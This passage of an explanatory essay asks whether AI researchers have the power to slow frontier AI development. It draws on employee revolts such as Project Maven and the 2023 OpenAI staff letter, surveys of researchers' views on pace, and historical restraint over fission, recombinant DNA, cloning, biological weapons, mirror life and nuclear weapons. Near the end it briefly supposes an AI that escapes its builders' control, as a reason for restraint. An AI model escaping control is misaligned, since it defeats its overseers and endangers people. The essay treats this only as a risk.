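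Even the directors of a frontier laboratory may have little say in a release. Helen Toner, who was on OpenAI's board in 2022, later said that the board learned about ChatGPT from Twitter. Governments have also begun to intervene. In 2026, the US government blocked new models from Anthropic and OpenAI on national security grounds, according to The Straits Times' *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn*. Both companies complied voluntarily until the government reversed its orders.

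### What limits the choice

Academics have the most freedom, but according to AAAI, the scale and cost of the leading models keep universities from developing them. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson found in *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023) that companies built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. Companies also hired about 21% of new AI PhD graduates in 2004 and almost 70% in 2020. A student who wants to work on the most capable models therefore has to join one of a few companies, where someone else decides how many chips she gets.

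Computing power is scarce inside the companies too. In July 2023 OpenAI publicly promised a new safety team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, 20% of the computing power it had secured so far. The team had chosen its problem, but other people controlled the chips. When Leike resigned ten months later, he wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

Academic careers depend on publishing, and reviewers favor some kinds of work over others. Abeba Birhane and colleagues read 100 highly cited machine learning papers for *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022). Most of the papers justified their work by citing improvements in areas such as performance or efficiency. Only 15% explained how the work met a need in society, and 1% discussed possible harm. Even if nobody tells young researchers what to study, they can learn from these papers what kind of work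 gets cited.

Companies can also restrict publication. The *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun holding back some papers on generative AI for six months to protect its lead. This weakens researchers' bargaining position, since it is harder to get another job if outsiders can't see their work. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticize the company, and some who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice within days of a press report.

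Large projects also divide the work so finely that nobody feels responsible for the whole. Google's report on its first Gemini models lists more than a thousand contributors. One person filters text, another speeds up the chips and a third writes tests, and none of them decided to build Gemini. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. *Excuses, Excuses*, an article on AI developers' moral agency, draws on earlier studies to argue that developers do feel responsible for more than their assigned role but lack a community of colleagues who would examine their choices.

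Finally, people who object to a laboratory's purpose tend not to work there. Salvaggio (2025), in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, describes a filter in AGI research that separates believers from unbelievers, since few students train for a career they consider impossible or undesirable. Suppose that half of 1,000 qualified people think it is wrong to build AGI. If one in ten of them joins a frontier laboratory, compared with half of the others, they will be 50 of 300 recruits, or 17%. If 20% of the objectors and 10% of the others then leave each year, objectors will make up 12% of the remaining recruits after three years, compared with 50% of the original group.

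The filter selects people who are willing to build AI, including some who join because they are worried about it. One academic who answered the AAAI survey complained that "my students graduate and do exactly the opposite of what the world needs". Companies also sometimes remove critics. Google pushed out Timnit Gebru, who led its AI ethics team with Margaret Mitchell, in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. Google said that Gebru had resigned. It fired Mitchell early the next year.

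### What developers say they can do

Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) provide the most detailed evidence about what happens when engineers object. For *It's about power*, they surveyed 115 people in the summer of 2022 about software the respondents had felt uneasy building, then interviewed 21 of them. The most common worry was military use, raised by 17 respondents, followed by privacy (14) and advertising (13).

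An objection's success depended largely on how much of the business it threatened. An engineer who found a fault in a simulation of construction cranes got an immediate investigation. A researcher who disliked facial identification steered his project toward checking whether two photographs showed the same person, but he did it by arguing that the team was short of staff. An employee of a payday lender objected to payday lending itself but saw no point in raising it, because "you're actually asking to shut down the business."

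Some people got results by refusing. One engineer told a manager that he would have to be written up or fired before he would rush out an update to hospital software, and management reconsidered. Others resigned. A respondent who turned down a contract found that the company hired someone else, and he wondered whether he should have taken the job and done it badly. But one interviewee was the only competent developer on his project and doubted it would survive without him, and another heard that the client had canceled after he left. Both projects were small and shaky, the kind that one person can most easily stop.

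People with savings or no dependents felt freer to refuse, while engineers on American work visas might have to leave the country if they lost their job and didn't find another quickly. Several interviewees described anxiety or depression after raising a concern. Only one had tried to organize a union, and he was doing it alone.

Widder and colleagues advertised for people who had ethical concerns, so their results can't show how common such concerns are. Only one interviewee worked for a large technology company at the time. Staff at frontier laboratories are generally richer and can find new jobs more easily, so money should constrain them less. But someone at such a laboratory who thinks nobody should build AGI is like an employee of a payday lender who objects to payday loans, because both object to their company's main purpose.

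Tricia Griffin, who has interviewed more than 40 AI developers, found that many had more authority than this suggests. In 2022 she asked 37 of them whether they could pause a project or withdraw part of a product while someone investigated a possible harm. Seventeen said they could, 13 could only take the matter to a manager, and seven could do neither. Sixteen thought developers should have this power, but 18 preferred that developers report a problem and leave the decision to others.

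The two studies are easier to reconcile given what each group wanted to do. Griffin asked about pausing to look for a fault, which most companies have some reason to allow. Many of the engineers in the other study wanted their employer to give up a feature, a client or a line of business. Griffin also recruited people, mainly through LinkedIn, who were willing to discuss ethics, so developers in general may think about it less than her participants did.

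Her interviews also showed that developers make ethical decisions, such as which data to throw away or how much accuracy to give up for fairness, but regard them as technical matters. In *AI's moral architects*, from Maastricht University, Griffin agrees that legal responsibility should rest with companies or their chief executives but argues that developers should still have to account for their choices.

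Institutions also take some objections more seriously than others. Widder (2024) argues in *Epistemic Power, Objectivity and Gender in AI Ethics Labor* that the field's habit of turning ethics into measurements makes objections based on people's own experience seem less legitimate. For example, a manager can act on a researcher's finding that a model fails 8% of its safety tests, but a researcher who thinks the model shouldn't exist has no test result to support her objection.

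Most developers also seem willing to build things they might regret. Researchers from the University of Oslo and the Peace Research Institute Oslo studied 421 software developers surveyed by a polling company in 2024. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports that more than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current employer, yet 74% said they would build a feature that restricted certain human freedoms, such as a tool for watching citizens. The question was hypothetical, and most of these people were presumably not AI researchers, but the figures suggest that regret doesn't usually lead developers to refuse work.

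### What researchers want

If most researchers wanted to slow down but couldn't, that would be good evidence that they lack power. Their continued work would show little about their power if most were happy with the pace. Several surveys have measured researchers' views on the pace of AI development.

In 2023 AI Impacts, a research group that studies expert opinion on AI, surveyed people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. The Decoder's *A survey of 2,778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community* reports the results. A team at University College London ran an even larger survey in the summer of 2024 for *Visions, values, voices* (2025), which Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) summarizes. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* covers the AAAI survey. Cybernews, a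 technology news site, ran the most recent survey, of 103 people who had published or contributed to AI papers. It ran online from October 1 to 9, 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

| Survey | Respondents | Views on the pace of AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | About 35% wanted it slower and about as many faster; 27% were content |
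| University College London, 2024 | 4,260 | About 40% opposed developing AI as quickly as possible; 29% were in favor |
| AAAI, 2024–25 | 475 | 70% opposed halting research until safety mechanisms were in place |
| Cybernews, October 2026 | 103 | 39.2% wanted to slow frontier AI, 15.7% to pause it and 25.5% to keep the current pace |

Opinion may have moved toward slowing down, but the questions differ too much to prove it. A person could consistently oppose both developing AI as fast as possible and halting research.

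The AAAI survey results are now mainly of historical interest, because most answers came in before reasoning models had spread and all of them came well before the acceleration of 2026. In total, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up existing approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Their doubt may also help explain the opposition to a halt, since people who thought AGI was far away had little reason to stop working on it. Even so, The Decoder reports that 82% favored public control of any AGI that a private company developed, and Salvaggio notes that 77% would rather design systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit than pursue AGI directly.

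The London team also asked whether AI research would inevitably lead to AGI, without specifying by when. Tech Brew reports that 51% said yes and 24% said no. People who said yes were more likely to favor fast development. Belief in inevitability could make people less cautious, or enthusiasts could simply be more confident that AGI will come.

Most people don't reply to these surveys, which weakens all the samples. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives a response rate of 15% for its own survey and 4% for the London one. AI Impacts was comparing its own work with a competitor's, but a low response rate is a problem for both. Suppose that 40% of all researchers want a slower pace and that they are twice as likely as the others to answer. This minority would then make up 57% of the respondents.

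Nobody knows which way the AI Impacts survey is biased. Mitchell, who later became chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she rarely answers emails from strangers asking for more work. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, she suggested that junior people and those eager to be heard are more likely to respond. She also objected that the survey left out AI ethics conferences.

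The AAAI sample is also limited because two-thirds of the respondents were academics and each respondent chose which topics to answer questions about. Only 31% answered the questions on robots and other AI with bodies, so the percentages on AGI may also come from far fewer than 475 people.

The Cybernews sample is the smallest. The reported percentages fit 102 people answering the question about pace, 56 of whom wanted to slow down or pause. Even if they were chosen at random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 65%. A random sample of the field would be hard to obtain, and Cybernews asked its questions only a few weeks after Coxon's resignation made the dangers of AI front-page news. About 44% of respondents were in Europe and 21% in North America, where most of the leading laboratories are. Playtech rightly warns against treating the result as a consensus.

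Researchers who want to slow down may also have different dangers in mind. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 3% of respondents named existential risks when the London team asked for their biggest worry about AI. In the Cybernews survey, 37.9% considered misuse by people the greatest risk of the next ten years, and 20.4% chose AI that pursues unintended goals. Someone worried mainly about disinformation might want stricter rules on products without objecting to the training of a larger model.

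These surveys are good enough to show that AI researchers aren't close to unanimous in either direction. They can't show how staff at frontier laboratories would vote, and refusal by those staff would matter most. Large numbers of them have twice made their wishes clear by acting together.

### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 Google agreed to help the US Defense Department with Project Maven, which used machine learning to pick out objects in drone video. Most employees heard about it early the next year. In April 2018 more than 3,000 of them sent Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, a letter that began, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." About 4,000 employees eventually signed, and around a dozen resigned.

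The signatories wanted Google to cancel the project and to adopt a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build technology for warfare. Google partly met both demands. In June it told staff that it would finish the contract but not renew it when it ran out in 2019. Pichai also published AI principles in which the company promised not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. He added that Google would continue to work with the military in other areas. That October, Google dropped out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit its principles.

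The project continued with other contractors. Palantir, a data analysis company, became the most important of them, and by 2025 the Pentagon had raised the limit on Palantir's Maven contract to about $1.3 billion. In February 2025 Google removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its principles, less than seven years after making it. Its managers had also become less tolerant of protest, and in April 2024 the company fired about 50 employees after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government.

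Google could give way to its staff in 2018 at little cost. Leaked emails put the first Maven contract at $15 million. Managers hoped it would grow to $250 million a year, but the parent company's annual revenue was over $100 billion. Losing even a few dozen AI specialists could have cost more than the contract was worth. The staff therefore had leverage over what Google built, but none over Palantir, where there was no comparable revolt. They also couldn't hold Google to its promise once the market for military AI had grown and public attention had faded.

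### The OpenAI staff letter

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on November 17, 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board belonged to a nonprofit that controlled the company, and its duty was to humanity rather than to investors, so on paper it was the body best placed to stop a frontier laboratory.

By Monday, most of OpenAI's staff had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned and brought back Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, who had quit in protest. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered every employee a job. Eventually more than 700 of about 770 employees signed, including Sutskever, who as a director had voted to remove Altman three days earlier.

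Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced Altman's return. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board, and Adam D'Angelo stayed. In less than a week, the staff had won almost everything they asked for. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024 and was still running the company in late 2026. By then Sutskever, Leike and many of their safety colleagues had left.

The simple model of how departures delay a project shows why the threat worked. One resignation delays a one-year project by only hours, but if 700 of its 770 equally productive workers leave, the remaining 70 need eleven years to finish it. Replacements would shorten this, but no company could hire and train 700 of them quickly. Leverage therefore grows much faster than the number of people who threaten to leave, and they lose nearly all of it if each acts alone.

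But these employees were not giving up much. They could have continued the same research at Microsoft, and the dismissal had put at risk a planned sale that would soon let them sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Some no doubt signed out of loyalty to Altman, and others because everyone around them was signing. Their chief executive and their largest investor both wanted them to succeed.

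Far fewer than 700 employees would probably have signed a letter demanding that OpenAI stop training larger models, though losing that many would have hurt the company just as badly. Microsoft would have had no reason to offer the signatories jobs, and their demand would have lowered the value of their own shares.

### Executives, investors and scarce staff

On one view, researchers have little power because executives, investors and states control the money, the chips and the releases. Staff can leave, but a determined chief executive can carry on without them. Widder and colleagues note that the head of Palantir said some of his favorite employees had left over the company's work for US immigration authorities, and that the company kept the contract.

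Even very senior researchers now ask outsiders for help. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that racing ahead regardless of the consequences "seems absurd" once one takes the stakes seriously. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that executives and researchers increasingly want governments, rivals and outside bodies to restrain the whole field. The July statement on pacing also appealed to the government and did not threaten to stop work.

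The opposing view is that researchers could do much more than they have tried to do. *Global Software Engineering in the Age of GitHub and Zoom* (2021) says technology workers have power because they are "a scarce and valuable asset." The enormous salaries companies pay leading AI researchers support this, as does how quickly OpenAI's board gave in. An engineer Widder and colleagues interviewed thought managers might ignore one person's ultimatum but could not do without a large part of their staff.

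The evidence partly supports both views. Executives control decisions about computing power and release, and no individual researcher can overrule them. A large enough group at one company probably could, at least for a time. Researchers seldom try, partly because many want to build AGI and the strongest opponents never joined or have left. Those with doubts face a collective action problem. Each may be willing to threaten to resign if 500 colleagues do the same, but whoever speaks first risks her job without knowing how many will follow. An open letter helps because people can watch the number of signatures grow before they commit.

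A revolt at one laboratory would leave the others running, as Maven showed. To slow the field, staff at several companies would have to act at about the same time, or one group would have to persuade its employer to push for a wider agreement. Neither has happened yet, although the July statement shows that employees of rival companies can organize together.

This leverage may not last, because it depends on laboratories needing their researchers, and AI is taking over more of the research. If 700 people had left OpenAI in 2023, the company would have had almost nobody to train its next model. Once AI systems can do most of that work, losing the same number of people could delay a company by only weeks. Researchers who hope to influence how AI is built would therefore have to use their leverage before they finish automating their own jobs.

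## Technologies that scientists and states have held back

Google's employees got their company out of Project Maven, but other contractors took over the work. A technology stays unbuilt only if everyone who could build it holds off, including those who expect to gain from it. Barnett and colleagues argue that such restraint cannot last when the technology offers a quick and overwhelming advantage. Scientists and governments have tried to hold back several powerful technologies since 1939, with mixed results.

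### Fission research, 1939 to 1940

Rotblat left the atomic bomb project by himself. Almost six years earlier, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had tried to persuade a whole field to keep its results from Germany. In 1933 he had thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which a neutron strikes an atom and releases more neutrons, which strike other atoms. By 1935, as Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret*, he was suggesting that nuclear physicists in Britain, the United States and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. Leading British physicists thought the chain reaction would not work, and the idea of keeping science secret was foreign to them.

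In January 1939 Szilard learned that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep further work secret, and Fermi answered, "Nuts!" By mid-March, groups at Columbia and in Paris had each found that splitting uranium releases new neutrons, which a chain reaction needs. The Paris group, under Frédéric Joliot, published its result. Fermi disliked secrecy but gave in to Szilard and Edward Teller, and asked the *Physical Review* to hold the Columbia papers.

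Szilard's plan protected each author's claim to a discovery. Physicists would still send papers to journals, which would record the date received but delay printing. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Within weeks Szilard and his friends had the support of prominent British physicists, a rival group in Washington and the editor of the *Physical Review*. Niels Bohr also agreed, though he doubted the plan would work.

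Joliot's team refused, which was enough to defeat the plan. They believed in open science and doubted that everyone would keep to a pact proposed, as far as they knew, by two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. If others published first, the team might lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power. They had also seen a press release that wrongly credited the Washington group with their discovery. On April 22 they published an estimate of three to four neutrons per split atom (the true figure is about 2.5). In response, scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and the news may also have helped start Soviet research.

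Szilard had more success in 1940. Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so a reactor could use graphite to slow neutrons down. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the figure, but George Pegram, a senior colleague, persuaded him to keep it secret. German physicists mismeasured carbon's absorption and turned to heavy water, but never had enough of it. Weart thinks publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Some later historians doubt this, because German army officials seem to have known that purer graphite would work and to have judged heavy water cheaper.

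That June two physicists at Berkeley published the first step toward making plutonium, without seeing its connection to bombs. Colleagues as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then wrote to journal editors, asking them to send papers on fission to a committee he chaired. The committee circulated sensitive papers to a few researchers and promised to publish them later with their original dates. Within weeks it controlled everything American physicists published on fission, with no government participation. It could check compliance because physicists published in so few journals. But Soviet physicists noticed that well-known American names had disappeared from the journals, and took this as a sign that the United States was working on a bomb.

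The fall of France had persuaded physicists who once thought secrecy improper to accept it. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley wrote to Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. The physicists held back publications but not the bomb itself, which Szilard wanted the United States to have before Germany. The case shows that competing scientists can coordinate quickly, but it also fits Barnett and colleagues' view that people will build a weapon this powerful.

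### The recombinant DNA pause

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA out of one organism and join it to the DNA of another. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would put DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, into bacteria. No one had fallen ill, but the signatories worried about what might happen if such bacteria escaped.

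As far as anyone knows, biologists complied. About 140 of them, from more than a dozen countries, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and replaced the pause with rules. Riskier experiments would need stricter containment, including the use of weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory, and a few experiments remained off limits. According to ORF Middle East, the Asilomar guidelines influenced the rules of the US National Institutes of Health and the biosafety levels that laboratories now use worldwide. The institutes could enforce their rules by withdrawing grants. Companies, which did not depend on those grants, mostly followed the rules too.

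The pause lasted about seven months, and officials relaxed the rules over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen. In 1978 researchers used bacteria to make human insulin, so biologists gave up very little, and only for a short time. Asilomar is good evidence that a small field with a few main funders can stop long enough to agree on precautions, but nobody there proposed giving up genetic engineering.

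### Human cloning and inherited gene editing

In 1996 scientists in Scotland produced Dolly the sheep, a clone of an adult ewe and the only live lamb from 277 attempts. Dozens of countries later banned cloning people. Some governments wanted to allow cloned embryos for research, so the United Nations could not agree on a treaty and adopted a nonbinding declaration in 2005 instead. The United States still has no federal law against cloning a person.

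Nobody has produced a verified human clone, though it is probably now technically possible. An Oregon team made cloned human embryos for stem cell research in 2013, and a Shanghai team announced cloned monkeys in 2018. No inspectors look for secret attempts, but few people want a clone, and doctors who tried to make one would risk deformities in the child, prison and disgrace.

The restraint on editing genes that children would inherit has already failed once. In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to make them resistant to HIV. Some foreign scientists knew of his plans, but the public learned of them only after the births. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. By 2020, about 75 countries prohibited pregnancies with edited embryos, but these bans may come under more pressure. Preventive, a San Francisco company,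 announced in 2025 that it had raised $30 million to study whether embryo editing can be made safe. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Sam Altman was among its backers.

Other scientists did not rush to copy He Jiankui, because a country with two gene-edited children gains no advantage that its neighbors need to match. But a company that secretly trained a much better AI model could quickly take customers from its rivals, who would then have a strong reason to break the agreement too.

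### Biological weapons

President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, and the United States had destroyed its stocks by 1973. Joy cited Nixon's unilateral decision as a precedent in 2000. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, prohibits countries from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons. Nearly 190 countries have joined, but the treaty has no inspectors to check compliance.

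The Soviet Union helped draft the Biological Weapons Convention, signed it and then expanded its weapons program. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an organization founded in the early 1970s that officially made drugs and vaccines. The wider program employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox and genetically engineered some germs to resist antibiotics. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some American experts believed them. The West learned the scale of the program only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

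A promise without inspections therefore failed to restrain one of the two most powerful countries for nearly two decades. But the United States kept its side while its main rival cheated, and suffered no obvious harm. Barnett and colleagues could reply that the United States already had nuclear weapons. American officials also feared that germ weapons would give poorer countries a cheap way to kill many people.

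That reply works less well for countries without nuclear weapons, which had no substitute of comparable power. They could have made biological weapons relatively cheaply, and most did not. Iraq was an exception, though it did not use its biological weapons in the 1991 Gulf War. These weapons act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the side that uses them, so their military advantage was never certain.

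### Mirror life

Amino acids and sugars come in left- and right-handed forms, and life on Earth uses almost entirely left-handed amino acids and right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems, viruses that attack bacteria and most antibiotics might not work against it, so it could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants.

In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries argued in *Science* that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Several of the scientists had seen building them as a long-term goal until their own analysis changed their minds, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. They published a 299-page technical report on the risks. Some of the risks may prove exaggerated, but nobody can confirm that without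 making the organism.

The scientists who warned against creating mirror bacteria were not asking people to give up much. The bacteria might be used to produce mirror-image drugs, which last longer in the body, but WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) notes that chemists could probably make enough of these molecules without the bacteria. It estimates that the ability to create mirror life is at least a decade away. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) contrasts mirror bacteria with nuclear weapons, which gave countries a strategic advantage and already existed when experts warned about them.

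For two years, scientists have heeded the call not to create mirror organisms. BBC Science Focus reported in July 2026 that no research group was known to be working on them, although the European Union, the United States and China had funded such projects, some as recently as 2019. ECOticias reports that the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy have said they will not fund this work. The US government barred federal funding for it in July 2026. UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a worldwide moratorium, and the Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*, whose leaders come from the United States, South Africa, Europe and China, is drafting rules for governments.

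But no binding international ban exists, and The Straits Times points out that many of the restrictions do not cover private funding. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert, said in The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* that he was disappointed not to see an immediate moratorium. Scientists also disagree about where to stop. Some would forbid building a mirror ribosome, which would let a mirror cell make its own proteins. But many steps toward a mirror cell also help researchers make useful drugs.

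Nobody can yet make a mirror bacterium, so nobody has had the chance to break the agreement not to. The agreement does show that researchers can abandon an ambition while the work is still difficult and few careers depend on it. AGI research met both conditions in 2005 but no longer does.

### Whether people could uninvent nuclear weapons

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi of the University of Edinburgh argue that the atomic bomb could be uninvented, contrary to a common view. They argue that designing a bomb takes tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and cannot fully write down, as with riding a bicycle. If designers stopped working and trained no successors, their skills would be lost when they died, and anyone who wanted a bomb later would have to reinvent much of it.

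Their evidence includes how badly physicists underestimated the original task. In 1942 Oppenheimer thought that three experienced physicists and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. Less than three years later, as MacKenzie recounts in *Knowing Machines*, Los Alamos had a technical staff of about 3,000, who had to learn how to shape plutonium, cast explosives without cracks or bubbles, and set off every part of a shell at almost the same instant.

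Copying the bomb was also slow. In June 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American design. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe, and Stalin gave them top priority, yet they took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it, as MacKenzie and Spinardi point out in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*. This was partly because they had to produce plutonium in a country that war had devastated. Britain also took longer than the Americans, even though several British scientists had worked on the American bomb.

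A later American case supports the thesis. In the 2000s the United States set out to refurbish some of its warheads and found that it no longer knew how to make one of their materials, code-named Fogbank. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the factory had kept few records and that nearly all the experts had left. Relearning the process cost tens of millions of dollars and delayed the work by at least a year, but the effort succeeded.

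MacKenzie and Spinardi set three limits on their own argument. Everyone now knows that a bomb is possible, which removes the greatest doubt the first builders faced. Engineers can learn some of the skills in nuclear power stations or by working with conventional explosives. A group content with a crude weapon might also avoid much of the difficulty. They therefore compare tacit knowledge to friction, which slows rearmament without preventing it. They think that after a long enough break, inspectors and intelligence agencies might detect an attempt to rebuild before it succeeded. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, extends the idea to the whole system around the weapons, including the institutions that maintain them and the meaning people attach to them.

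AI would probably be harder to uninvent than nuclear weapons. A frontier laboratory also relies on tacit skill, for example in noticing why a large training run is going wrong. But a trained model is a file, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run it without knowing how to train one, whereas Soviet scientists who had Fuchs's drawings still had to build a bomb. People may also be able to use the model to learn how to build its successor. A long halt would therefore have to secure the existing models as well as let the skills fade.

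### How common restraint is

Katja Grace of AI Impacts thinks technological restraint is much more common than people assume. In *Let’s think about slowing down AI* (2022), she writes that the world "barely pursues any technologies". She lists valuable ones that people have slowed or avoided because of safety or ethical concerns, including nuclear power, fracking, genetically modified food, geoengineering and new recreational drugs. She says US regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection kills 500,000 people a year worldwide. She adds that countries have barely pursued the genetic modification of people, even though it could make those countries more competitive and they have no explicit agreement to hold back.

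Even technologies that nobody opposes can go undeveloped for a long time. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mold killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, though around 300,000 Americans a year were dying of bacterial infections. Grace concludes that economic forces are weaker than people commonly think.

AI Impacts has tried to put numbers on this. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases where someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm that would fall on others. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives rough estimates for the three cases it has investigated:

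| Technology | Value given up | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate) | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed the experiments it would need |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Local opposition grew into national movements; accidents |
| Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives for COVID-19 | Review boards weigh harm from a trial more heavily than harm from delay |

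These sums are so large that it is hard to believe societies adopt whatever is profitable. But most of the value would have been spread across the world. A country that cooled the planet would also have cooled it for its rivals, and a faster vaccine would have saved lives everywhere. So the estimates show that people forgo large benefits, but they are weaker evidence that a country would forgo a technology that would let it overpower its neighbors.

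Grace's list is also a collection of examples rather than a sample, so it cannot show how often people hold back, especially as abandoned technologies leave few records. AI Impacts counts only harms that would fall on other people, but an AI that escaped control could also kill its builders, which gives them a further reason for restraint. Grace argues that nobody has more reason to build an AI that would probably ruin its builder than to build any other useless machine. But the builders may not believe this until it is too late.

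### The dispute over decisive advantage

Barnett and colleagues would dismiss most of these cases because the technology had a substitute or would have brought benefits only slowly. They regard nuclear weapons as the true test and give three other examples of failed control. Catholic monarchies licensed and censored printers but could not stop the growth of Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption as a munition and promoted a chip with a back door for officials, but within five years encryption software had spread around the world.

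In all three examples, one authority tried to contain something that already existed and that other people could easily copy. The examples are a fair comparison for a trained model that has leaked onto the internet, but a poor one for a model that only a few companies could train. They also do not show what happens when everyone capable of building something agrees not to.

The record on nuclear weapons is also more mixed than Barnett and colleagues suggest. President John F. Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Sweden, Brazil and several other countries worked toward a bomb and stopped, and South Africa built six and dismantled them. Some of these countries had American protection as a kind of substitute, and others gave in to pressure. These countries are counterexamples if the premise is that no society forgoes such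 a technology, but nuclear weapons support the premise if it is only that some society will always build it. The weaker version may be enough for those who fear AI, since one careless builder could endanger everyone.

Drago objects that Barnett and colleagues started with the claim that technologies appear almost as soon as they are possible, then narrowed it to technologies with a decisive advantage. He calls the narrower claim unfalsifiable, since they could always deny that an abandoned technology had such an advantage.

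Drago's own example is renewable energy. Fossil fuels once had no good substitute, and solar and wind power could not compete on price. Governments and investors supported them anyway because of climate change, until they became as cheap as fossil fuels. Drago puts their share of electricity production at close to half, which is too high. Renewable sources, including hydropower, supply about a third of the world's electricity. His figure is nearer their share of generating capacity.

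Renewable energy weakens the reply about substitutes, although people still burn enormous amounts of coal and oil and so have not given up a decisive technology. Barnett and colleagues treat a substitute as something a society happens to have, but people spent decades developing renewable energy. Drago hopes AI developers will likewise build systems that help workers compete instead of replacing them. He admits this would be difficult, and companies that can sell full automation would have a strong reason not to wait for such systems.

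### A measure that could prove the premise wrong

To test the premise, someone has to estimate a technology's advantage without looking at whether people built it. A simple score would be

*D* = (*V* − *S*) / (1 + *r*)ᵀ

where *V* is what a country or company would gain from being the only one to have the technology, *S* is what it could get from the best substitute, *T* is the number of years before the gain arrives, and *r* is the yearly rate at which the decision-maker discounts the future. Barnett and colleagues' reply about nuclear power is that *S* was large, and their reply about cloning is that *T* was long. At a discount rate of 10%, a gain 25 years away is worth only 9% of its full value today, compared with 83% for a gain two years away.

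Researchers would take these numbers from documents written before the decision, such as military assessments, budget requests and business plans. They would set a threshold for a "decisive" advantage, then check whether any technology above it was held back for, say, thirty years by everyone able to build it. A single clear case would refute the claim that this never happens.

The estimates should reflect what people believed at the time, even if they were wrong. In the 1960s some American officials expected to dig canals and harbors with nuclear explosives. The United States set off 27 test explosions to develop such peaceful uses but ended the program in 1977. A historian who knows the outcome might score the advantage near zero, but the officials who began the program would have scored it higher.

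Even if somebody had built every decisive technology so far, that record probably could not show that the next one is almost certain to be built. Suppose there have been five such technologies. If each had a 45% chance of being held back, all five would still be built about 5% of the time. Ruling out a chance of being held back above 5%, with the same confidence, would take 59 technologies built in a row, and history probably does not contain that many decisive ones.

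AI would score very high. Its builders expect *V* to be enormous and *T* to be short, and none of the technologies that people have held back for decades clearly combined the two. But the score for superintelligence also depends on whether its owner could control it. If a builder sees a 10% chance of losing everything, and counts that loss as more than nine times the possible gain, *V* is negative. Evidence about the danger can therefore change what people do even if the commercial pressure stays the same.

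### How AI compares with these cases

| Technology | Capable actors | Cost | Visibility | Speed of payoff | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
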